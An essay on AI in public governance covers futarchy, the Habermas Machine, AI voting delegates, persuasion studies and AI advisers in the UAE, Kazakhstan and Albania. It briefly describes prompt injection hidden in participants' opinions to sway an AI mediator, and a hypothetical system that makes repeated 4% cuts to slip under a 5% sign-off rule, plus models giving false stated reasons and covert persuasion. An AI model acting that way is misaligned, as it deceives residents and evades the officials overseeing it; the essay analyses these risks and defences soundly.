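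*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that good timing is not enough, because the market's decision itself reveals information. The essay imagines a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market would approve such a waste only in good times, a bet on approval becomes a bet on good times.

Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull always lowers it by 1. If the market approves the bull in 90% of good times and 10% of bad times, expected welfare is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 79 = 97 given approval and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82 given rejection. The bull wins by 15 points, although it makes everybody worse off. The same logic could lead the market to reject a useful bailout, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

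Hanson and others have suggested deciding some cases at random, which weakens the link between approval and good times. If coin flips decide 5% of cases, the bull's lead in this example shrinks only from 15 points to 14.2. Removing the lead would take coin flips in almost 94% of cases. Another version settles bets only in the random cases and treats prices as advice in the rest. The essay objects that a contractor could then push up the price of its own bid at little risk. If 1% of cases are random and officials follow the price 80% of the time in the others, the contractor wins through the price in about 79% of cases and has its bets settled in only 0.5%.

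The bronze bull example works only if traders share a belief about what approval means, and the essay admits that the opposite belief would get the statue rejected. The effect also weakens when everyone already knows how the economy is doing. Approving more nurses' visits in one city reveals very little about the economy, so futarchy looks safer there than for a bailout. There is little evidence from actual use. At Ford, markets on which car features customers would like overestimated the low-priced ones, which fits the theory, but the company may have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them. Dynomight would like more conditional markets, with officials treating the prices as sceptically as any other correlation, which would in effect make the markets advisory.

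People can vote on the goal and still not control the agenda. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses futarchy in DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on how to run them, often using digital tokens. A few people may choose the exact question and the values built into it, even if the members then approve both in a routine vote.

### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

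Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, adapted futarchy to AI in a 2025 essay that compared AI to an engine and people to a steering wheel. In his design, people supply a small amount of careful judgment, and many competing AI systems extend it to cases that nobody has time to examine. No single AI is in charge, and the organisers can replace any of the systems without changing the rules.

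*Distilled human judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation staff member, describes one form of this. It gives the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. Competing models grade all 1,000, and the organisers favour those that agree best with the teacher on the 100. In the city, experienced nurses could assess 100 clients chosen at random, and the model that came closest to their assessments would decide the other 900 cases. Those cases would be at level 4 if the clients could appeal to a nurse, and at level 5 otherwise.

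Checking a sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the model and the nurses would disagree. If the winning model matches the nurses' decisions in 90 of 100 sampled cases, it would probably differ from them on between 40 and 140 of the remaining clients. The true number may be higher, because the winner was the best of fifty models and its score is partly luck. Testing it on a second set of cases, kept back until the contest is over, would correct for that luck but not for the nurses' own mistakes, which a model that imitates them well will repeat.

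The post describes two competitions, one to divide funding among Ethereum's core open-source projects and one to identify wallets run by bots. Both are good places to start because a mistake in awarding a software grant does much less harm than a mistake in deciding someone's care.

According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, Buterin has called "AI becomes the government" a dystopian goal that would produce "slop" while AI is weak and disaster once it is strong. He thinks the main weakness of DAOs and democracies is a shortage of attention. That is a good reason to ask people fewer and better questions, but doing so gives a lot of power to whoever selects the questions.

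### When people voted on rules that AI designed

People can try out the AI's policy and vote on it instead of writing down a goal. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this at DeepMind with an investment game, described in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each group of four, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three each received the same amount, 10 or fewer. Players privately chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out. If the referee shares the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of it (1.6 divided by 4), so each player ends up with more coins by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

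The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games. They then trained an AI to design a sharing rule that would win these simulated players' votes. Finally, new groups played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
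| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule from an AI trained on perfectly rational simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid per vote | 62.4% |

The winning rule rewarded people for giving a large fraction of what they had, which favoured the poorer players, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4% against the third rival, which was no clear advantage. The AI trained on rational players catered to the three poorer players at the expense of the rich one, who then stopped contributing, and everybody ended up with less.

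These results are solid for a game, but the players did not know which referee was human and might have voted differently if they had. They could vote only between complete rules and could not veto individual payouts. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win majorities could sacrifice minorities, and suggest building protections into its objective function. They present the method as a way to design policies and reject the idea that it supports an "AI government".

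A follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), moved further towards advice. In it, an AI handed out money from a shared pool that survived only if players paid enough back. When everyone received equal amounts, only 5% of games reached the fortieth round with all four players still active. When payments depended on past repayments, no game did, because a player who once gave nothing back got nothing from then on. When the AI set the payments, 65% of games reached the fortieth round with at least one player active, and 55% of those still had all four. The AI stopped paying players who failed to pay back, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back in.

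The researchers studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. A fraction *w* of the pool goes out equally and the rest follows past repayments, with

*w* = (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup>,

where *R* is the size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. At 90% full, only about a tenth of the money goes out equally; at 99% full, about four fifths does. This rule did about as well as the original AI. A retrained AI later earned players more in total, but it divided the money less equally, and players preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand.

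That preference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers explained the simple rule to players but told them only what the AI was aiming for. A council could still use the same method. After an AI had searched thousands of ways to allocate care, the council could work out why the best one succeeds and adopt a rule that it can print in a leaflet. The 2025 team describe this as "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

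Larger simulations are harder to trust. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a project called the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated world where artificial workers gathered wood and stone and built houses. The workers learned to dodge tax by moving income from one year to another. According to the review, such results are only as good as the model and its fit to the data. In the investment game, the researchers could check their simulated players against thousands of real ones, but no finance ministry can do this with a new tax before introducing it.

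### A legislature delegates a bounded task

Legislatures already hand work to bodies that know more than they do and may have different aims. An environmental agency writes detailed rules that few legislators could write, and courts that are no more expert still manage to supervise it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the same body of law can guide delegation to AI. He is writing about decisions on how to govern AI itself, such as when a company must test a new model for dangers, but most of the conditions he takes from American law would apply to home care too:

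1. The delegation has a specific and limited purpose. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates questions of major importance.
2. Some matters stay with people. Caputo suggests critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, which humans should design themselves or oversee closely.
3. The AI follows a set process and gives its true reasons. In "hard look" review, a court checks whether an agency considered the evidence and explained itself, even if the judges can't tell whether the answer is right.
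4. The public gets notice and a chance to comment, and the AI has to address the comments.
5. An accountable person signs off where the stakes are high, for example on a risk threshold or a very large shift of resources.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a way for communities to govern AI agents together and gives criteria for choosing tasks. It favours tasks that affect an identifiable group of people, have reversible effects, produce results somebody can verify, and recur regularly. It rules out weapons, where safety has to come first, and general-purpose chatbots, which have no definable community. Home care fits these criteria fairly well. The city knows who its clients are and can restore a cancelled visit the next week, although it can't undo a fall that happened in the meantime.

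In the city, the council could start by passing a resolution that requires the AI to divide the budget each quarter so that as many clients as possible can live safely at home. The AI publishes a draft with its reasons. Clients and nurses have three weeks to comment, and the AI revises the plan or explains why it has not. Small changes then take effect unless an official vetoes them (level 3), while large ones need an official's signature (level 2). Clients can appeal, an auditor reviews a sample of decisions, and the council can vote to revoke the AI's power. The resolution could also expire after two years unless the council renews it.

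The comment period is better than the other designs at gathering local knowledge. Caputo notes that people affected by a decision often know things that the agency doesn't. The nurse who sees that a client has stopped cooking would have a formal way to report it, and the AI would have to respond.

The demand for true reasons is the weakest part of the analogy. An agency leaves memos and minutes, and its staff can testify. A language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any decision, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that decision. Caputo replies that researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, and that this might eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about a human official's motives. Those methods are still imperfect, but software also allows a simpler test that no court can perform on an agency. If the AI reports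 that it cut a client's hours because her daughter had moved in, an auditor can remove the daughter from the file and run the case again. If the AI still cuts her hours, the stated reason was not the real one, or at least not the only one.

An intelligible principle is also harder to write for software than for an agency. "As many clients as possible can live safely at home" leaves open how much extra risk is acceptable to keep one more person out of a care home. An agency would work that out in public over several years, with objections from courts and legislators. The AI, like any optimising system, needs that risk as a number from the start. Caputo points out that legislatures and courts keep adjusting how much freedom agencies have. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them. A council should be at least as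 reluctant to let an AI system interpret its own instructions.

Sign-off rules can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose an official has to approve any change of more than 5% to the nursing budget. A system that cuts it by 4% every quarter never needs approval, but after two years the budget is 28% smaller. A system could start doing this without anyone intending it if it scores better when its plans go through without delay. The council can prevent this by measuring each change against the last plan that a person approved.

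## Can AI help citizens deliberate and vote?

When an AI system helps a council plan home care, it works for officials, and residents mostly get to comment or appeal. AI could also work for residents, either as a mediator that helps people who disagree find a position they can all accept, or as a delegate that argues or votes on one person's behalf. There is better evidence for mediation, most of it from one large British study.

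### The Habermas Machine

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents to discuss a public question. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and some members talk far more than others. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the open discussion with an AI mediator. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Google DeepMind tested the mediator on 5,734 people in the UK.

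Participants in a group never talk to each other. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Around five people each write a short paragraph in private, giving their view on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that might speak for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how she would rank the candidates.
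4. The system treats these predictions as ballots, holds a simulated election, and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The people rank those statements themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements in light of the criticisms and selects among them in the same way. The people rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

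The voting rule in step 4 has to choose among dozens of candidate statements, many of them nearly identical. Suppose three of five people want a lower voting age with safeguards, which the model has worded in three ways, and the other two want no change. If everyone voted only for a favourite, the three could split their votes and "no change" would win with two. The machine's rule compares statements in pairs, so each of the three versions beats "no change" by three to two. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, credit the simulated election with most of the machine's success.

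To compare the machine with people, the 2024 team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. It gave the mediators some training and promised them a bonus for winning statements. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

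After criticizing the first statement, groups preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of cases, and a further experiment showed that this wasn't just because they had put more work into it. The revised statements also gave more weight to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

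People's opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous on the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. However, opinions seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation recruited to match the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Separate groups could all shift the same way on asylum because they heard good arguments, or because the mediator's statements were slanted that way. In an exploratory analysis, the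 researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people's views moved.

### What a group statement leaves out

The assembly skipped the stage at which members normally hear from experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and assumes they already know the subject. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that home visits cost more than hospital stays, the machine may well write a statement that all five endorse.

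Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Maximising endorsement favours vague statements, since everyone can sign "the city should offer good care". Tessler and Bakker's team reply that a statement can also record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. Such a statement would be more useful to a council, which needs to know what residents still disagree about.

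In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. The machine's training data, target and method of adding up preferences all involve choices about what deliberation is for. The developers know this, and for an earlier version they tried rules ranging from weighing everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. Choosing between these rules is as political as setting the relative value of bread and laundry in a planner's objective function, but much harder for a participant to see.

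Since 2024, researchers have mostly studied related uses of AI in groups. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best candidate when the relevant facts were scattered among the members. An AI that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out the facts that favoured the right candidate, but the experiment covered only 46 discussions in three conditions. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* reports that the technology office of Washington, D.C. used a Stanford platform in a public listening session on AI in government. The main conclusion was that citizens wanted AI to make it easier to deal with the government. But people who come to a session on an AI platform may be unusually keen on AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less willing to join a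 deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they already distrusted AI, so inviting a representative sample of citizens may not produce a representative group of participants.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, an online tool that predates today's chatbots, uses simpler statistics to look for agreement. Participants post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they cannot reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports.

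One of its measures estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies these chances together. For each group, the estimate is

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2),

where the extra 1 and 2 stop a statement with only a few votes from getting an extreme score.

Suppose 80 passengers and 20 taxi drivers are discussing a ride-hailing app. All the passengers and none of the drivers agree that the app should operate without restrictions. This statement has 80% support overall, but its score is 81/82 × 1/22, or about 0.04. If 56 passengers and 14 drivers agree that every driver should carry passenger insurance, that statement has only 70% support, but its score is 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. Anyone who wants a high score therefore has to write something the other side can accept. But twenty people who agree to vote against everything could form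 their own group and lower every score.

The best-known test of Polis took place in Taiwan. In 2014 students occupied the parliament over a trade deal with China, and afterwards a government minister asked a community of civic programmers for a better way to consult the public. They created vTaiwan, which combined Polis with public meetings. In 2015 participants used it to discuss the dispute between Uber and taxi drivers. They started out in opposing camps but came to agree on points such as insurance and licensing, and the government included much of what they agreed on in new rules the following year.

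By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with more than two dozen issues, and most had led to some government action. But ministries decided whether to bring it an issue and did not have to act on the result. Volunteers did much of the work, and the government used the process less as the officials who supported it moved on. vTaiwan never went beyond level 1 delegation, because participants could tell the government what they agreed on, but the government could stop consulting them.

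### Team Mirai's AI interviewer

A political party has a stronger reason to keep asking citizens for their views, because it wants their votes. Team Mirai, a Japanese party led by the software engineer Takahiro Anno, won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026 (The Star, *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan*, 2026). The party uses a chatbot to interview people about its policies and help them propose changes.

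Anno had tried something similar as a candidate in 2024, when he accepted 87 suggested changes to his platform, some of them only technical. After the party introduced a chatbot, the first version of its manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026). One person's public-health proposal was accepted within a day and became national policy nineteen months later. Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) reports that constituents have spent about 8,000 hours with the AI interviewer since 2025, which would take one full-time employee more than four years to hear.

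The chatbot lets the party take in many people's suggestions, but the party still chooses which to adopt, and the number of suggestions doesn't show how many led to changes. People who enjoy talking to a technology party's chatbot are also unlikely to resemble the electorate. The developers of an earlier chatbot, which answered questions on Anno's behalf, had blocked detailed answers on certain terms, but outsiders could at least discover this because the party published the code.

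The party's influence now depends on ordinary parliamentary bargaining. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) describes the party's plan to cooperate with the ruling side and other opposition parties case by case, and to submit bills jointly. A resident's suggestion may have to go through several rounds of negotiation conducted without a chatbot.

### Delegates that vote for a citizen

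Interviews and group statements still take up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on AI mediation. A mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's taxes and another's hospitals has to give up one or the other. Voting on every policy separately would avoid this but take too much time. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which a personal software agent, or "digital twin", learns a citizen's preferences and applies them to proposals she has not read.

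*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether language models can predict people's political choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs from a list of 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. They compared the predictions with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's. The models generally did better than the rule, so they had learned something about people beyond party loyalty, but the rule is a weak benchmark for a system that would vote on a person's behalf.

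The models worked better as an aid to surveys. When the researchers used a model to fill in missing answers from a random sample, they got a better estimate of what everyone in the study wanted than from the sample alone. A city could use AI this way without anyone giving up their vote.

Delegates also need good data about the people they represent. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) builds language models of members of Congress from the posts on their official Twitter accounts. Most citizens have never published their opinions on hundreds of policies, so their delegates would have to infer more of their views, probably from what similar people think.

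Who has final authority depends on the arrangement. A delegate that recommends a vote is at level 2, and one that votes unless the citizen objects is at level 3. At level 3, a busy citizen facing 200 proposals a year would be in the same position as the minister who signs whatever her department gives her.

### Why 90% accuracy can still pick the wrong winner

Suppose 100,000 people vote through AI delegates, and each delegate has a 90% chance of voting as its owner would. The result could be almost perfectly reliable or completely wrong, depending on whether the errors favour one side, so its reliability can't be inferred from each delegate's accuracy alone.

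Suppose 52,000 people support a proposal and 48,000 oppose it, and about 10,000 delegates get their owner's vote wrong. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to be misrepresented, about 5,200 supporters will be counted as opponents and 4,800 opponents as supporters. Most of these errors cancel, and the proposal still wins with about 51,600 votes. Chance would typically move that total by only about 100 votes, so the side with more support is practically certain to win.

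Now let more of the 10,000 errors fall on supporters:

| Supporters counted as opponents | Opponents counted as supporters | Votes for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 | 4,800 | 51,600 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 48,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 42,000 |

Accuracy per person is 90% in every row. Once more than 6,000 errors fall on supporters, the proposal loses. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the bias grows with the electorate.

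In small bodies, even random errors have little chance to cancel out. If nine councillors are split five to four and each sends an AI delegate that votes as the councillor would 90% of the time, the side with five councillors wins only about 71% of the time.

Delegates that all use the same language model are quite likely to lean the same way. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found a shared lean in a different setting. Shao replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from one participant's original answer. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in two checks that Shao added after seeing the results, but their consensus did not indicate that they were right. Part of the difference may arise because about a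 fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did, but the gap remained when Shao compared groups with similar participation. Political arguments differ from logic puzzles, but a council that relied on such agents might think that its residents had agreed when they had not.

Delegates whose positions never change would be wrong in another way. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds. A delegate trained on what its owner believed before the discussion would miss that shift. Letting delegates persuade each other could address this, but it can go badly wrong, as it did with Shao's agents.

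Delegates and mediators also read text from strangers, some of whom will try to manipulate them. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British deliberation experiment to test "prompt injection" on AI-written consensus statements. The attacker hides an instruction or a manipulative passage in an opinion, hoping the model will follow it instead of weighing it. The attacks' success depended on their rhetoric and on how evenly opinion was divided. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences, including software that detects injections before the mediator reads them. Organisers should keep the original opinions so that participants can check a suspicious statement against them.

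### Could the AI steer the people it serves?

An AI that mediates a discussion or briefs voters could also influence them for its own or its owner's purposes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how strong that influence can be in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 18,978 text conversations, an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind, mostly on British policy questions. The researchers measured opinion change on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

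| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In one test, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

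The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations normally contained about 37 checkable claims, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive a speaker was, whether or not the claims were true. People hardly noticed when more of the claims were false.

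Briefing voters is therefore riskier than mediating between them. The Habermas Machine writes statements of about 126 words, which the whole group reads and criticises. A chatbot that briefs residents before a vote can give each of them dozens of claims in a private conversation. Limiting the length of its answers would help, but not enough, since the slower AI still matched coached debaters, who moved opinions by almost 10 points.

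Covert persuasion in everyday use looks much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation, after eight weeks with a normal chatbot, shifted it by 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because in ordinary life a chatbot can't make anyone sit through a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign that AI's success in studies has carried over to real politics.

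That is good news about chatbots in general, but less so about official ones, because a citizens' assembly does make people sit through a political discussion and the AI is certain to be on topic. The 21 points may be a better guide to what an AI briefer could do if told to persuade. The timing of the vote matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If an assembly voted on the afternoon of the briefing, nearly all of the effect would remain.

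Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with a language model, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. Disclosing the AI's purpose works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a plain label had little effect, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports giving people a short warning before the conversation.

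A city could also instruct its briefing system to tell the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) found that AI could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as readily as weaken it, but was much less effective at promoting one when told to give only accurate information. This works well for conspiracy theories because few facts support them. In a dispute over nurses' visits and housework, plenty of facts support each side, and a system could steer residents just by choosing which ones to mention. Residents would be better protected if supporters of each option wrote their own part of the briefing and everyone received the same text.

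## What do AI advisers in cabinets and state boards do?

The United Arab Emirates has AI advisers for its cabinet, Kazakhstan lists an AI system among the directors of a large state fund, and Albania has an AI minister. These systems are closer to power than the AI mediators and chatbots researchers have tested on volunteers, but there is much less evidence about them, and most of it comes from the governments themselves.

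| | UAE: Cabinet AI Advisor | Kazakhstan: SKAI | Albania: Diella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Makes recommendations to ministers | A board seat and, according to the fund, a vote | The title of minister, but no working role in tenders yet |
| Documented activity | Launched in September 2026 with 32 specialised advisers | Took part in six board meetings | Answers questions on a public-services website, gives speeches and video messages |
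| Published evidence of effect | None in the launch announcement | No votes in the annual report | None for procurement, where the new system is still to come |
| Who answers for errors | Ministers | The human directors and the government that appoints them | The prime minister politically, but the procurement law names no liable institution |

### The United Arab Emirates: from advice to execution

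The Emirati government first planned to use AI as an adviser. In June 2025 it announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026, which is level 2 delegation at most.

The official language went further in April 2026, when the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). He said that AI could already carry out a series of actions "without human intervention", but he also called it a partner "to support decisions". The 50% target covers both AI that supports decisions (levels 1 and 2) and AI that makes them (level 3 and up), so a government could meet the target whether its officials approve every decision or only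 hear appeals.

A ministry could also meet the target without changing much. Federal bodies handled more than 308 million transactions through 1,633 digital services in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. If the target counts services, a ministry could hand over the least-used half of its services. Handing over a few popular ones might be enough if the target counts transactions.

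Ministers have a strong reason to meet the target however they can, because the government will assess them during the two years on how well and how fast they adopt the new systems. The government also promises to keep checking the systems' performance and impact as it extends them from one ministry to the next. Still, a minister who delays a launch because the agent keeps misreading applications could be rated as slow, even though the delay may serve residents well.

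The cabinet later assigned the work to a team in each ministry or federal body, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each team, headed by the minister or chief, will introduce the agents, set targets and choose the indicators for judging the change. This puts a known person in charge of each project, but it also lets the teams choose some of the measures used to judge their own work. The government plans to train 80,000 employees, from ministers to new recruits, in using AI agents. The training could help them catch an agent's mistakes if it covers more than how to operate the tools.

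The Cabinet AI Advisor, which the cabinet launched on 2 September 2026, looks like a return to advice. Its 32 specialised advisers analyse the policies and laws that come before the cabinet. They estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare each proposal with practice abroad, and make recommendations. They also follow up on decisions around the clock. The advisers use approved sources, which should make it harder for a planted document to mislead them, but whoever approves the sources can leave out an inconvenient study.

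At that meeting the cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the Advisor. The stated aims are continuity and speed. "Issuing" may only mean that software drafts and circulates decisions ministers have already made. It could also mean that a decision takes effect between meetings unless a minister objects, which would be level 3. Sheikh Mohammed's remark that the government's "decisions are continuous" fits the second reading slightly better, but it is a slogan rather than a rule of procedure. The announcement does not specify which decisions the framework covers or who can stop one.

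Ministers will probably rely heavily on the Advisor's summaries in either case. At the same meeting, they approved rules for autonomous vehicles, a school curriculum and an ecotourism policy, and authorised the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. No minister can study all of that closely. Cabinets with such agendas already depend on what civil servants choose to tell them, so the Advisor may take more real authority from officials than from ministers. It could also return some authority to a minister who uses it to check a department's paper.

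The government planned to review its progress with AI at its annual meetings on 8–10 November. The figures in the September announcement, such as 92% satisfaction with priority digital services, describe 2025, before the agent plan began. They are a useful baseline, but satisfaction surveys miss wrong decisions that nobody noticed. To find out whether the Advisor improves cabinet decisions, the government would have to record what ministers intended before they saw the Advisor's recommendation, what they then decided, and how the policy turned out.

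### Kazakhstan: a director with a vote

Kazakhstan's state fund Samruk-Kazyna, whose companies work in oil and gas, energy, transport and mining, has an AI on its board. In October 2025, the fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member" of the board "with voting rights", which formally gives it more power than the AI advisers in the Emirati cabinet.

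SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. That could be valuable because the longest-serving human director joined in 2020. SKAI might flag that a proposal repeats something the board tried and abandoned a decade ago, and doing so doesn't require a vote.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* now describes the seat a little differently, listing SKAI as one of eight directors from 26 September 2025 but not as one of the four independent directors. The audit committee consists only of independent directors, so SKAI presumably cannot join it.

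SKAI's legal status is also unclear. The fund says its criteria for directors follow Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies. The criteria in its governance code cover management experience, education, business reputation and conflicts of interest, and it is hard to see how a language model would meet most of them. The fund lists SKAI as a director, but a court might not accept its vote if somebody challenged a close decision.

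Conflicts of interest are a particular difficulty. Directors have to declare them and do not vote when they have one. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. The software gains nothing from a decision that favours Kazakhtelecom, but someone who can change its instructions might.

If all eight directors attend and a proposal needs more votes for than against, SKAI can affect the result only when the seven human directors split four to three. It can then join the three and produce a tie. If tied proposals fail, SKAI can block a proposal that four of the seven people support. If the chair has a casting vote and is one of the three, SKAI's vote allows the chair's side to win.

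The chair is Kazakhstan's prime minister. The government already owns the fund and appoints its board, so it has easier ways to get what it wants. But the example shows why directors should know who writes SKAI's instructions.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* states that SKAI took part in six board meetings. It does not show how SKAI voted or identify a decision that SKAI changed. The board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, so six average meetings would have covered about 23. That is a small sample, but listing SKAI's positions next to the human directors' votes would at least show whether it ever disagreed with them.

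Even a published vote would need some explanation, because a language model has no position on an investment until somebody asks it a question, and its answer can change with the wording. If staff can ask repeatedly, or show it management's proposal without the objections, they can choose the vote they want. The fund could prevent this by fixing the question and the documents in advance, recording the model's version, and accepting only the first answer.

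The fund is also developing SKAI assistants for finance, investments, procurement, legal services and other areas, and plans to combine them into one. If these assistants help write the board's papers and a closely related system then votes on them, the directors may mistake its vote for an independent second opinion.

### Albania: the minister and the chatbot

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister to oversee public procurement. He said Diella was immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

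Corruption gives Albania good reason to try something new. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites 30 prosecutions of former senior officials and 10 convictions in corruption cases. Digital procurement can help even without an AI minister, because it records who handled each document.

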